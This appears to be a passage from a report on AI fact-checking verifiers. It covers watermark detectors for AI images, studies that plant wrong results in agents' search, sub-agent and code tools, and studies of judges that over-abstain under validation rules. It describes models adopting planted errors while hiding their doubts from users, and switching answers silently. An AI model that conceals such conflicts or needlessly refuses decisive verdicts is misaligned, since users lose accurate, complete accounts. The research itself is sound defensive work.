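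These numbers are invented, but Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, found similar ones for OpenAI's SynthID check. The check found the watermark in 36 of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model (18%) and in none of 200 real photos. Most of the images it missed were posted before OpenAI seems to have started adding the watermark, around 25 April 2026. The check found it in none of the 145 images posted on X in the four days before that date, but in 36 of the 55 posted from then until 28 April. Over the whole sample, a "no watermark" result would again lower a 50% chance that an image is AI-generated to about 45%.

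The value of a hit is less certain. Ali calculates that with no false alarms in 200 real photos, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.83%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a hit would have a ratio of only about 10. The real photos also dated from 2014 or earlier, so they can't show how the detector handles photos from current phones and editing apps.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five possible false alarms. Google's detector flagged images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Their denials don't prove the images were real, but Google updated the detector after the investigation.

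The chance that a flagged image is fake also depends on how common fakes are. If 1% of images are fake, an image flagged by the invented detector has only about a 66% chance of being fake, even with a likelihood ratio of 190.

Even a correct hit doesn't necessarily refute the claim that accompanies an image. For example, someone may have used AI to remove a distracting object from the background of a genuine news photo. A watermark would then show that AI edited the file, but the photo may still be good evidence that the event took place.

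### What the detectors cover

The value of a negative result depends on what share of fakes the detector can recognise. If the invented detector flagged 60% of fakes instead of 19%, a negative result would lower the probability that an image is fake from 50% to about 29%. If it flagged 95%, the probability would fall to about 5%.

Detector coverage has grown during 2026. On 7 October, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, after limiting it to selected users such as journalists and researchers. According to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), it recognises content from Google and three partners, and Google plans to add Apple. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reviewed several other detectors after the summer.

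| Detector | What it recognises | Media | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google SynthID Detector | Watermarked content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio | Misses content from other companies' generators |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI content with SynthID or C2PA metadata | Images, audio | Misses images made before OpenAI added watermarks |
| Meta's detector | Content with Meta's own watermark | Images, video, audio | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
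| TikTok's detector | Content from ByteDance apps such as TikTok and CapCut | Images, video | Can miss content with damaged watermarks or no metadata |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Statistical traces of AI generation, without a watermark | Video | Gave the EBU mixed results in a demo |

Using several watermark detectors covers more generators, but some generators aren't covered by any of them. Heavy compression or editing can also hide a watermark. The EBU found that SynthID failed to flag a photo of a Google AI image on a screen. People who want to deceive can pick a generator that doesn't add watermarks or try a tool advertised as removing SynthID watermarks. So the detectors probably catch a smaller share of deliberate fakes than of AI images in general.

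The wording of a negative result can make these limits clear. Novak uploaded an image from Grok, a chatbot whose images don't carry SynthID. Google's website reported that it had found no watermark, that AI from a SynthID partner was "unlikely" to have made the image, and that the image might come from another organisation's AI.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini, says that if the check finds no watermark, Google AI didn't create or edit the item. But the same page warns that small edits may not carry a detectable watermark and that repeated alterations can make one undetectable.

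A verifier should therefore record a negative result as "no watermark found", list the generators the detector covers, and look for other evidence of the image's origin. In the White House case, reverse-image searches traced the unaltered photo to Noem's earlier posts, which gave the reporters direct evidence of the alteration regardless of which program made it.

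## Why models accept wrong tool results

A verifier can still reach the right verdict after a tool returns a wrong result if its model rejects the result or checks it against another source. In experiments published in 2026, models frequently accepted wrong results even on questions they could answer correctly without a tool. They also rarely reported to the user that the result disagreed with their own answer.

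### When the tool contradicts memory

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) gives the example of a small language model that was asked who played Colonel Potter in the television series MASH. Without a tool, the model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When a tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer, the model changed its answer to match.

Switching was a mistake here, but it would have been right if the model had remembered the wrong actor. Varlamov and colleagues distinguish four cases, each with its own best response:

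| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory is right** | Give the answer both agree on | Keep the remembered answer |
| **Memory is wrong** | Follow the tool | Reject both answers, report the conflict and abstain |

A model that always trusts the tool fails in the right-hand column, and one that always trusts its memory fails in the bottom row.

A better rule would depend on how reliable each source is for the question. Suppose a search tool is right 80% of the time, the model's memory of a well-known fact is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the odds favoring memory over the tool are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or nearly 5 to 1. For an obscure fact, if the model's memory is right only 40% of the time, the odds are 0.40 × 0.20 to 0.60 × 0.80, or 1 to 6, so the model should follow the same tool. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025)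 similarly reports that, in real models, most of the harm from tool evidence occurred when the model's support for its own answer already exceeded the tool's expected support.

### Altered results from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted wrong content in the results of three tools and tested 14 models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemini, Gemma, GPT and DeepSeek. Their adoption rate measures how often the planted content reached the final answer when a tool had returned it. The override rate is the same measure, limited to questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

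For web search, the researchers used 418 factual questions and had another model rewrite the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that summarises a document for the main one. The researchers replaced one headline claim in each summary, so that one, for example, described the Transformer, the design behind current language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

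The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number it printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

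A model that lacks a fact has good reason to rely on a search, so a high adoption rate doesn't necessarily indicate bad judgement. The override rates are more worrying. The four GPT models solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the wrong result on about half or more of the problems they could solve. Without a tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a search.

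Even on questions whose answers never change, Yang and colleagues found an override rate of 53.9% in search. Some of the switches on other questions might be sensible, because the model's knowledge could be out of date.

Models did reject many obviously wrong results. They adopted the planted answer only 12.6% of the time when it came from an unrelated question, for example when search results named "11" as the German chancellor. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time. Part of the difference may be that a made-up name at least looks like an answer to a question about a person.

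In arithmetic, models adopted 56.3% of wrong results with the correct sign but 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They also caught more errors in addition than in logarithms. This fits the broken-calculator experiments in *Tools Fail*, where models found errors more easily in problems they could solve themselves.

No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted only 4.9% of the wrong code results but 67.7% of the wrong search results. Even Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the lowest adoption rate in search, adopted 41.1% of the wrong results.

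### Longer tasks and larger models

Yang and colleagues then tried tasks closer to practical use. The override rate was 21.4% on arithmetic word problems and 47.3% on search questions that needed several facts in sequence. It reached 91.9% when the agent had to answer multiple-choice questions about a long document using only a sub-agent's report, which it had little basis for rejecting. Without the report, the models chose the right option 40.3% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, so some of the correct answers they gave up may have been lucky guesses.

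Another test combined a code executor with either search or a sub-agent. In each of 54 problems, six models had to find a literary fact with search or the sub-agent, look up its value in a supplied table and use that value in a calculation with the code executor. They solved more than 98% of the problems when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with the sub-agent and 19.8% with search. Override rates ranged from 48.3% to 65.6%.

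Having two tools didn't help because each checked a different part of the claim. The search tool checked the author and the code executor checked the sum, so neither could catch the other's errors. A second tool protects a verifier only if both tools test the same part of the claim.

The researchers also ran a smaller search test on four larger models, with 90 questions and one attempt per question.

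| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are lower than the 56.4% average for the 14 models, but the two tests used different sets of questions. The estimates are also too imprecise to show which of the four models is the most resistant. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

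Planted errors may also be more persuasive than accidental ones. *ToolGate* (2026) studied tools that help a model interpret images and planted no errors in them. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong and the model had been right before the call. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these (13.9%). However, it could still look at the image, whereas an agent in a search experiment can check the results only against its memory.

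### Small models with one wrong result

MemToC covers the choice between tool and memory in more detail, but only for small models. Varlamov and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions. They asked each model for its best guess without a tool, then showed it the question with a right or wrong tool result. They also told the model that it couldn't call the tool again. Two annotators had reviewed the wrong tool results for plausibility.

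The four instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, followed the tool about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When their own answer was correct and the tool's was wrong, they kept their answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When their answer was wrong and the tool's was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they still repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases.

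These rates depend on the wording of the instructions. Across three versions of the prompt, the share of correct answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 percentage points. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen2.5 first under one wording and last under another. Testing with only one prompt is therefore a poor way to choose a model for a verifier.

Varlamov and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which kept 21% of its correct answers, somewhat more than the smaller models did. But after an explicit tool error, it abstained in only 44% of cases, compared with 74% to 99% for the smaller models. Size may not be the cause of either difference, because the larger model was also from a newer generation and ran in a compressed format.

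### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Models sometimes accept a wrong result even when they show signs of detecting a problem. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, nearly every model ran more code when the executor's results were wrong. The researchers also examined the written reasoning of six models in runs that ended with the planted wrong answer. In such runs with the code executor, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time, and stated the correct value 73.0% and 64.2% of the time.

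The figures for GPT and Gemini were mostly lower, but their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, which can omit doubts. The label "conflict" was also broad and included remarks about rounding and formatting. The share of runs in which the reasoning contained the correct value is therefore more informative.

Users seldom learned of these doubts. Only 4.2% of the final answers that contained planted search or code results warned the user, or 1.5% without Muse Glimmer. In MemToC, annotators read 120 answers given after a wrong tool result and found none that acknowledged a disagreement with the model's own knowledge.

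Models may accept wrong tool results partly because of how the results are presented. Yang and colleagues showed six of the models the same wrong numbers in three ways. Adoption was 40.2% when the numbers were presented as code executor output, 3.8% when they appeared under a heading marked "Context", and 1.8% when they were presented as supplied by the user. However, only the code executor prompt told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, so the models may partly have been following instructions.

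For search results, changing the format did not help. Models adopted them 75.4% of the time when they came through the tool, 77.4% when they came from the user and 82.7% when they appeared under the heading. In MemToC, two of the five models were less likely to repeat a wrong answer when it was presented as a retrieved passage, and the other three showed no clear difference.

Repetition may also make models more likely to accept a wrong result. In the main search test, every new query brought more results with the same wrong answer. The code executor applied the same factor each time, so a model that ran its program again got what looked like confirmation. A better check would have been a sum with a known answer, such as 1 + 1, because a result of 3 would have shown that the executor was broken.

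In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), models judged conflicting results from cybersecurity tools. When they followed a corrupted result, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed.

### Instructions and reliability labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how to handle a conflict. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. In each cell below, the first figure is the adoption rate when tool results are wrong, and the second is accuracy when they are correct.

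| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare the result with prior knowledge | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify a conflicting result with another tool call | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose the conflict to the user | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

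Comparing tool results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong results the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject correct information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Verification did not, on average, make models reject more correct information, so it is the better default. It may also help more in practice than in this test, where a second search could only return the planted answer again.

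The effect of the instruction to verify varied a lot between models. With the code executor, it cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not lower Gemma-4-31B's.

Tool providers can also label results by reliability or source. When Yang and colleagues marked wrong search results as having "low" reliability and told models to consider the label, the rate at which models adopted those results fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high" label, the rate was 74.9%, and with a named source such as Reuters or Reddit, it was 71.1% to 72.4%. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers labeled only wrong results, so it is unclear how often a "low" label would lead a model to reject a correct one.

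Even with the best of these measures, the adoption rate in search stayed above two thirds. Instead of leaving checks to the model, the code that runs the verifier could enforce them, such as by requiring a second source before accepting a decisive verdict.

MemToC shows another drawback of warnings. With its standard wording, telling Qwen2.5 that tool outputs may be wrong raised the share of correct answers it kept from 11.9% to 40.3%, but also reduced how often the model abstained after an explicit tool error, from 88.8% to 11.4%. A different prompt, which asked models to state any conflict and answer "unknown" if they couldn't resolve it, made Llama much too cautious. Llama followed a correct tool in 23.5% of cases, down from 87.8%.

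### Training

Yang and colleagues also trained three open models to resist wrong search results, using several standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, made all three less accurate when the search results were correct. Adding examples of models resisting wrong results didn't reliably help. It lowered the rate at which Qwen3-30B adopted wrong results from 83.1% to 78.6%, but raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate from 68.8% to 78.6%.

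Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. It lowered adoption of wrong tool results in all three models, by at most 4.7 points. Only the reduction for Qwen3-30B was clearly distinguishable from chance, and that model also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the tool results were correct. Another method, GRPO, rewarded correct answers whether the tool was right or wrong. It mostly preserved accuracy but reduced adoption only for Qwen3-30B.

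Distillation trains a model to match another model's outputs. In Gemma-4-12B, it raised adoption slightly, from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%, and sharply reduced accuracy with correct results, from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%. All the training runs were small. The supervised method with resistance examples used 258 recorded runs, and DPO used 327 pairs, so larger datasets might work better.

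Varlamov and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained each model on questions with both right and wrong tool results, then tested it on new questions. Training counted as a success if it helped the model keep correct answers without making it less likely to follow a correct tool. Llama and Gemma both met this standard. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers they kept by 14.3 points for Llama and 17.0 for Gemma, while DPO raised it by 5.8 and 9.3.

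Mistral's much larger gain, 41.8 points with supervised fine-tuning, came mostly from learning to ignore the tool. It followed correct results 27.6 points less often and abstained after 16.2% of tool errors, down from 73.9%. Qwen didn't improve with either method. In Varlamov and colleagues' fine-tuning and prompting experiments, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method reduced abstention after tool errors or on unanswerable questions.

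A model whose tool is unavailable may still remember the right answer, so less abstention is not always bad. But a verifier that guesses when a search result is missing gives a verdict without evidence. Anyone who trains a model to resist bad tools should therefore also test it with correct results and failed calls.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tried to change the models' internal activity directly. In three models, a simple classifier could tell almost without error from this activity whether a code result the model went on to accept was correct or altered. They then shifted the activity in the direction associated with altered results. A small shift reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong results from 23% to 29%, but the strongest shift cut its accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%. The other two models became less accurate with wrong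 results or barely improved, even where adoption fell. All three models contained the information needed to detect the error, but shifting their activity did not reliably produce correct answers.

### Recovery when later results are correct

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found much better outcomes. The researchers started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration.

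The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 71% to 78%. However, in 54.8% of the runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually missed fluent false statements.

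The HotpotQA results are compatible with the high adoption rates above because the HotpotQA agents could search again and get correct results. In the search tests by Yang and colleagues, further queries returned the same planted answer, and in MemToC the model could not make another call. The HotpotQA agents had also already answered the same questions successfully, which excludes questions that were too hard for them.

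The studies also measure different outcomes. An adoption rate measures how often the agent gives the planted answer when the tool returns it, while the recovery rate measures how often the agent's final answer is correct. An agent that rejects the planted answer but gives another wrong one lowers the adoption rate without raising the recovery rate.

Another experiment suggests that access to a correct source matters. In *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), agents received a misleading summary of earlier information but could search the original archive. All 34 correct answers, from one untrained and two trained versions of a model, came from runs that had used the archive. But none of these experiments tested the same models on the same questions with both honest and false later results, so the size of the effect is unknown, and differences between the models and questions may account for part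 of the gap.

Silent recovery can be a problem for a verifier even when the verdict is right. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a model that received 29 from a calculator when the correct value was 30. The model continued with 30 without calling the tool again or mentioning the error. The record therefore contains a result of 29 and a conclusion based on 30, with no explanation for the change. A validation rule that compares the verdict with the evidence might then overturn a correct verdict. To prevent this, the verifier should record which result it rejected and why.

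### Conflicts with the user and between records

Tools that work correctly don't help if the agent fails to notice that their results contradict other information. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou et al., 2026) tested nine models on 238 simulated conversations with three kinds of conflict. In some, the user made a false claim, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asked for an import tariff based on it. In others, a customer's email address matched a record in a shop's database but the name did not. In the rest, one contact record was outdated and another was current.

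To succeed, an agent had to point out the conflict without revealing or changing protected data. No model did well on all three kinds of task. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 79.7% of the tasks with outdated records but in only 7.0% of those with a false statement. MiniMax-M3 had the best score on false statements, 67.6%, but scored only 38.0% on mismatched customers.

A fact-checking prompt presents the claim as something to test, so a verifier might do better on false statements than these assistants did. The other two conflicts arise in ordinary claim checking, when a search returns a different person with the same name or last year's figure. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested seven models as fact-checkers. Like the assistants, they differed in how readily they resisted or followed evidence that contradicted their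 prior answers.

### Models not yet tested

None of the four main studies in this section tested any of the strongest public models as of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) or the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The closest evidence comes from the 90 search questions that Yang and colleagues gave to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. They did not test these four models with the sub-agent or the code executor, or try any of the remedies on them. MemToC includes no proprietary models.

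Newer models may resist wrong results better, since larger models generally had lower adoption rates in the tests by Yang and colleagues. But with the code executor, GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more wrong results (58.0%) than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (54.6%). Anyone who builds a verifier on a newer model would have to measure the model's adoption and override rates with the tools the verifier will use.

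## Wrong verdicts reached from the right evidence

One claim in the FEVER dataset is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to the country's prosperity. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran this claim through their verifier, the search found the sentence that refutes it, which describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it put "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule requires a supporting passage for every supported verdict, and there was none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

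The final label was wrong even though the search had worked and the judge had understood the evidence. Searching again would not have helped.

### Tracing the evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues studied how often errors arise after the search. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a later set with claims written to mislead verifiers) and 100 from AVeriTeC. Because the datasets list the evidence that annotators relied on, the researchers could check whether this evidence was in the collection, among the candidates the search returned, and in the packet the judge read. They also saved the judge's verdict before and after applying the validation rules.

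The verifier checked every claim under two conditions. In the first, it searched small stores that contained only annotated evidence: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer pairs for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search succeeds there, so most remaining errors must come from later stages. In the second, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, the full set of web documents archived for the claim. The judge in both conditions was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

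Two of the four validation rules are familiar. The stance rule requires a matching passage, and the coverage rule requires the evidence for a supported verdict to cover the claim. The conflict rule requires the judge to answer "conflicting evidence" if and only if it has marked passages on both sides. The attribution rule applies to decisive verdicts on claims with a reporting word such as "said", "announced" or "according to". It triggers a second model call, which checks whether the cited passages establish who said what, and when. Any verdict that fails a rule becomes "not enough information".

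### Errors with complete evidence

In the small stores, a single search put all the reference evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had such evidence. The verifier still gave the wrong label for 78 of the 293 claims, including 62 with reference evidence. In 56 of those 62 cases, the judge had received all the reference evidence. In two others, the packet had lost part of it, and the remaining four were operational failures, such as a reply in an invalid format.

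Of the 56 errors with a complete packet, 33 were abstentions on claims with a decisive reference label. The judge itself abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave another verdict, which a rule changed to an abstention. A table of final verdicts would therefore overstate how often the judge abstained.

Errors of this kind also occur outside fact-checking. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analyzes 200 errors made by a question-answering system and attributes 32.5% to failed retrieval and 31.0% to a model that answered wrongly after receiving the correct evidence.

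### What each rule did

The rules overturned 24 verdicts across all 293 claims. Overturning a verdict counts as harmful if the judge was right, beneficial if "not enough information" was the correct label, and neutral if both the judge's verdict and the replacement were wrong.

| Rule | Verdicts overturned | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
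| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The conflict rule did no harm, because all five verdicts it overturned were wrong.

The stance rule's five neutral cases all resemble the Labor Day claim. The judge's reasoning and passage stances pointed to "refuted", but its verdict field contained "supported". The rule detected the contradiction but could only replace one wrong label with another. Taking the verdict from the stances would have given the correct label all five times. Two of the three harmful cases were supported claims that could only be verified by combining two passages. The judge had marked each passage as partial support, so neither met the requirement alone.

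Most of the damage came from the attribution rule. It was applied to 15 claims and overturned ten verdicts, seven of them correct. Two of those seven claims didn't report a statement. One was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. The word "declared" triggered the review, which rejected a correct refutation that relied on a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date. The other was that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", and the program parsed "states" as a verb. In other cases the review blocked refutations that relied on evidence that the claim came from a satirical site.

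These errors fell mainly on AVeriTeC, whose real-world claims often report what someone said. The judge was right on 71 of the 100 AVeriTeC claims before validation, and the verifier was right on 65 afterwards. Labelling every claim refuted would have given 66 correct verdicts. With the rules, the number of correct verdicts rose from 80 to 81 on FEVER and stayed at 69 on FEVER 2.0.

The word list that triggers the review is a flaw in this system, and a better one might avoid much of the loss. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate of the validation rules, as with any other component. They don't recommend removing validation, since a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader.

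### Why the judge abstained

In the 15 cases where the judge itself abstained, it often required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. For example, it had evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film but didn't count this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. It also treated "started living" as ambiguous when a claim used the phrase to mean "was born".

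On AVeriTeC, the judge abstained on four claims that came from satirical or fabricated stories. The annotators had labelled these claims refuted, but the judge answered that the passages did not cover the event itself. It abstained on another four that needed a further step, such as dividing two stated numbers to check a percentage. The researchers sorted these cases with help from the language model Claude, and nobody independently validated the categories.

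Some of these abstentions are defensible. A film can be both science fiction and horror, and a satirical source doesn't prove that an event never happened. How much inference to allow is partly a policy choice that depends on how harmful a wrong verdict would be. A builder could state in the judge's instructions which inferences it may make, such as whether a satirical origin counts as refutation.

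### Ten judges and the same packets

To find out whether these problems were specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical packets for all 293 claims, 215 of which had a decisive reference label.

| Judge | AVeriTeC accuracy | Abstentions on the 215 decisive claims | Of these, caused by a rule | Correct verdicts gained or lost through the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72% | 17 | 10 | +4 |
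| Qwen 3.8 27B | 68% | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 66% | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 64% | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 53% | 82 | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 56% | 60 | 5 | +3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 60% | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 48% | 40 | 8 | −5 |

Every judge abstained on some decisive claims, and the smallest judge did so least often. For nine of the ten judges, most of these abstentions were the judge's own. At least seven judges abstained on the same 26 claims, which suggests that those claims, their packets or their labels were difficult. The researchers hadn't checked whether these packets contained all the reference evidence, so some abstentions may have been correct given the evidence the judge received.

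The effect of the rules depended on the judge. The 9-billion-parameter model gained four correct verdicts, partly because this test used an earlier version of the system without the attribution rule. Muse Glimmer lost 15 correct verdicts. It often returned "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, so the coverage rule, which had overturned nothing in the main test, overturned 15 of its verdicts.

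Eight of the ten judges produced contradictions like the one in the Labor Day case, 27 in total. Taking the verdict from the stances would have been right in all 14 cases from Qwen models but only 5 of the 13 from other models. A repair rule that works for one judge may therefore turn another judge's abstentions into wrong decisive verdicts.

Using a larger judge does not always fix excessive abstention. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, by the same research group, a 27-billion-parameter judge was also right less often than the 9-billion-parameter one because it abstained more. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which language-model judges return decisive verdicts when they should report a conflict, even though non-decisive verdicts are available to them.

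### Identical requests with different verdicts

The main judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same input. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the single-search procedure twice on the small stores, with settings meant to make the output repeatable (a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed). For each of the 293 claims, the judge received the same request in both runs, but its verdict changed for 20 of them. Seven verdicts went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. In the full collections, 32 verdicts changed between two runs.

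These changes largely cancel out, so overall accuracy can look stable while individual verdicts change. They also limit what small comparisons can show. The order of the passages may also matter. Leaving out the step that ranks candidates by relevance changed the order of the evidence for 31 AVeriTeC claims, and accuracy was 61% instead of 65%. The researchers therefore don't treat differences of up to four points as evidence that one method is better.

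The cause may be the software that runs the model. To save time, a server can reuse earlier calculations when a new request starts with the same text as a previous one. This can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this effect on 80 tool-using tasks. Repeated runs matched exactly without reuse, but with it Qwen2.5-7B took a different path in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to 4 bits. The judge in the fact-checking experiment also had 4-bit weights, and its server logs show reuse. But Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test whether reuse caused the changed verdicts, and they couldn't explain one of their repeat runs.

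### From small stores to full collections

When the verifier searched the full collections, its accuracy with a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The errors on claims with reference evidence also moved to earlier stages.

| Point at which reference evidence was missing, or other error | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
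| In the collection, but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but dropped from the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Operational failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict with complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. In the full AVeriTeC collections, evidence counts as complete if the packet contains a passage from every web page the annotators cited, even if it's the wrong passage. Even by this loose standard, most errors in the full collections involved missing evidence. This fits Usmanova and colleagues' finding that accuracy rises considerably when reference evidence replaces retrieved evidence. Whether search or judgement limits a verifier depends on how hard the evidence is to find.

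The verifier's loss of accuracy on Wikipedia came almost entirely from claims labelled "not enough information". It labelled 49 of those 65 claims correctly with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, and in 48 of the 51 errors it returned a decisive verdict. Missing evidence had little to do with the loss, because the verifier was right about as often as before on claims with reference evidence: 56 of 66 on FEVER, down from 57, and 45 of 62 on FEVER 2.0, up from 44.

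For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store contained nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. Wikipedia has pages on these subjects, and the judge evidently treated some of their content as proof. The new verdicts differ from the labels, but some of the labels may be wrong, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the new verdicts were justified.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They asked nine models both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Related text can also mislead a judge when a decisive verdict is possible. On the climate claims in the study by Usmanova and colleagues,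 two Llama models were 19 and 24 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

The drop in accuracy on AVeriTeC is harder to interpret because the evidence changed form. The small stores contained annotators' answers, which sometimes state the fact-checker's conclusion, while the full collections contained the text of web pages. At least one cited page was missing for 60 of the 99 claims that cite web pages. But accuracy fell just as much on the other 39 claims, where all the pages were available, from 26 correct verdicts to 13. Every cited page reached the packet for only six of those 39 claims.

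### What more searching cost and gained

Pavlíček and colleagues tested four ways to search further. With the "gate", the model reads the packet and can request up to two more searches. With the "ledger", it writes up to three questions, searches for each and follows up on those still open. The "dependency controller" checks each intermediate answer before using it in the next query. The fourth is a tool agent that decides when to search, read and rank passages, taking up to twelve steps.

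In the small stores, these procedures had almost nothing left to find. None was consistently more accurate than a single search, and they used two to nine times as many model calls. The full collections were a fairer test, because the single search had not found complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims.

| Procedure, full collections | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
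| Single search | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | about 1 |
| Single search, second run | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% | about 1 |
| Gate | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Ledger | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

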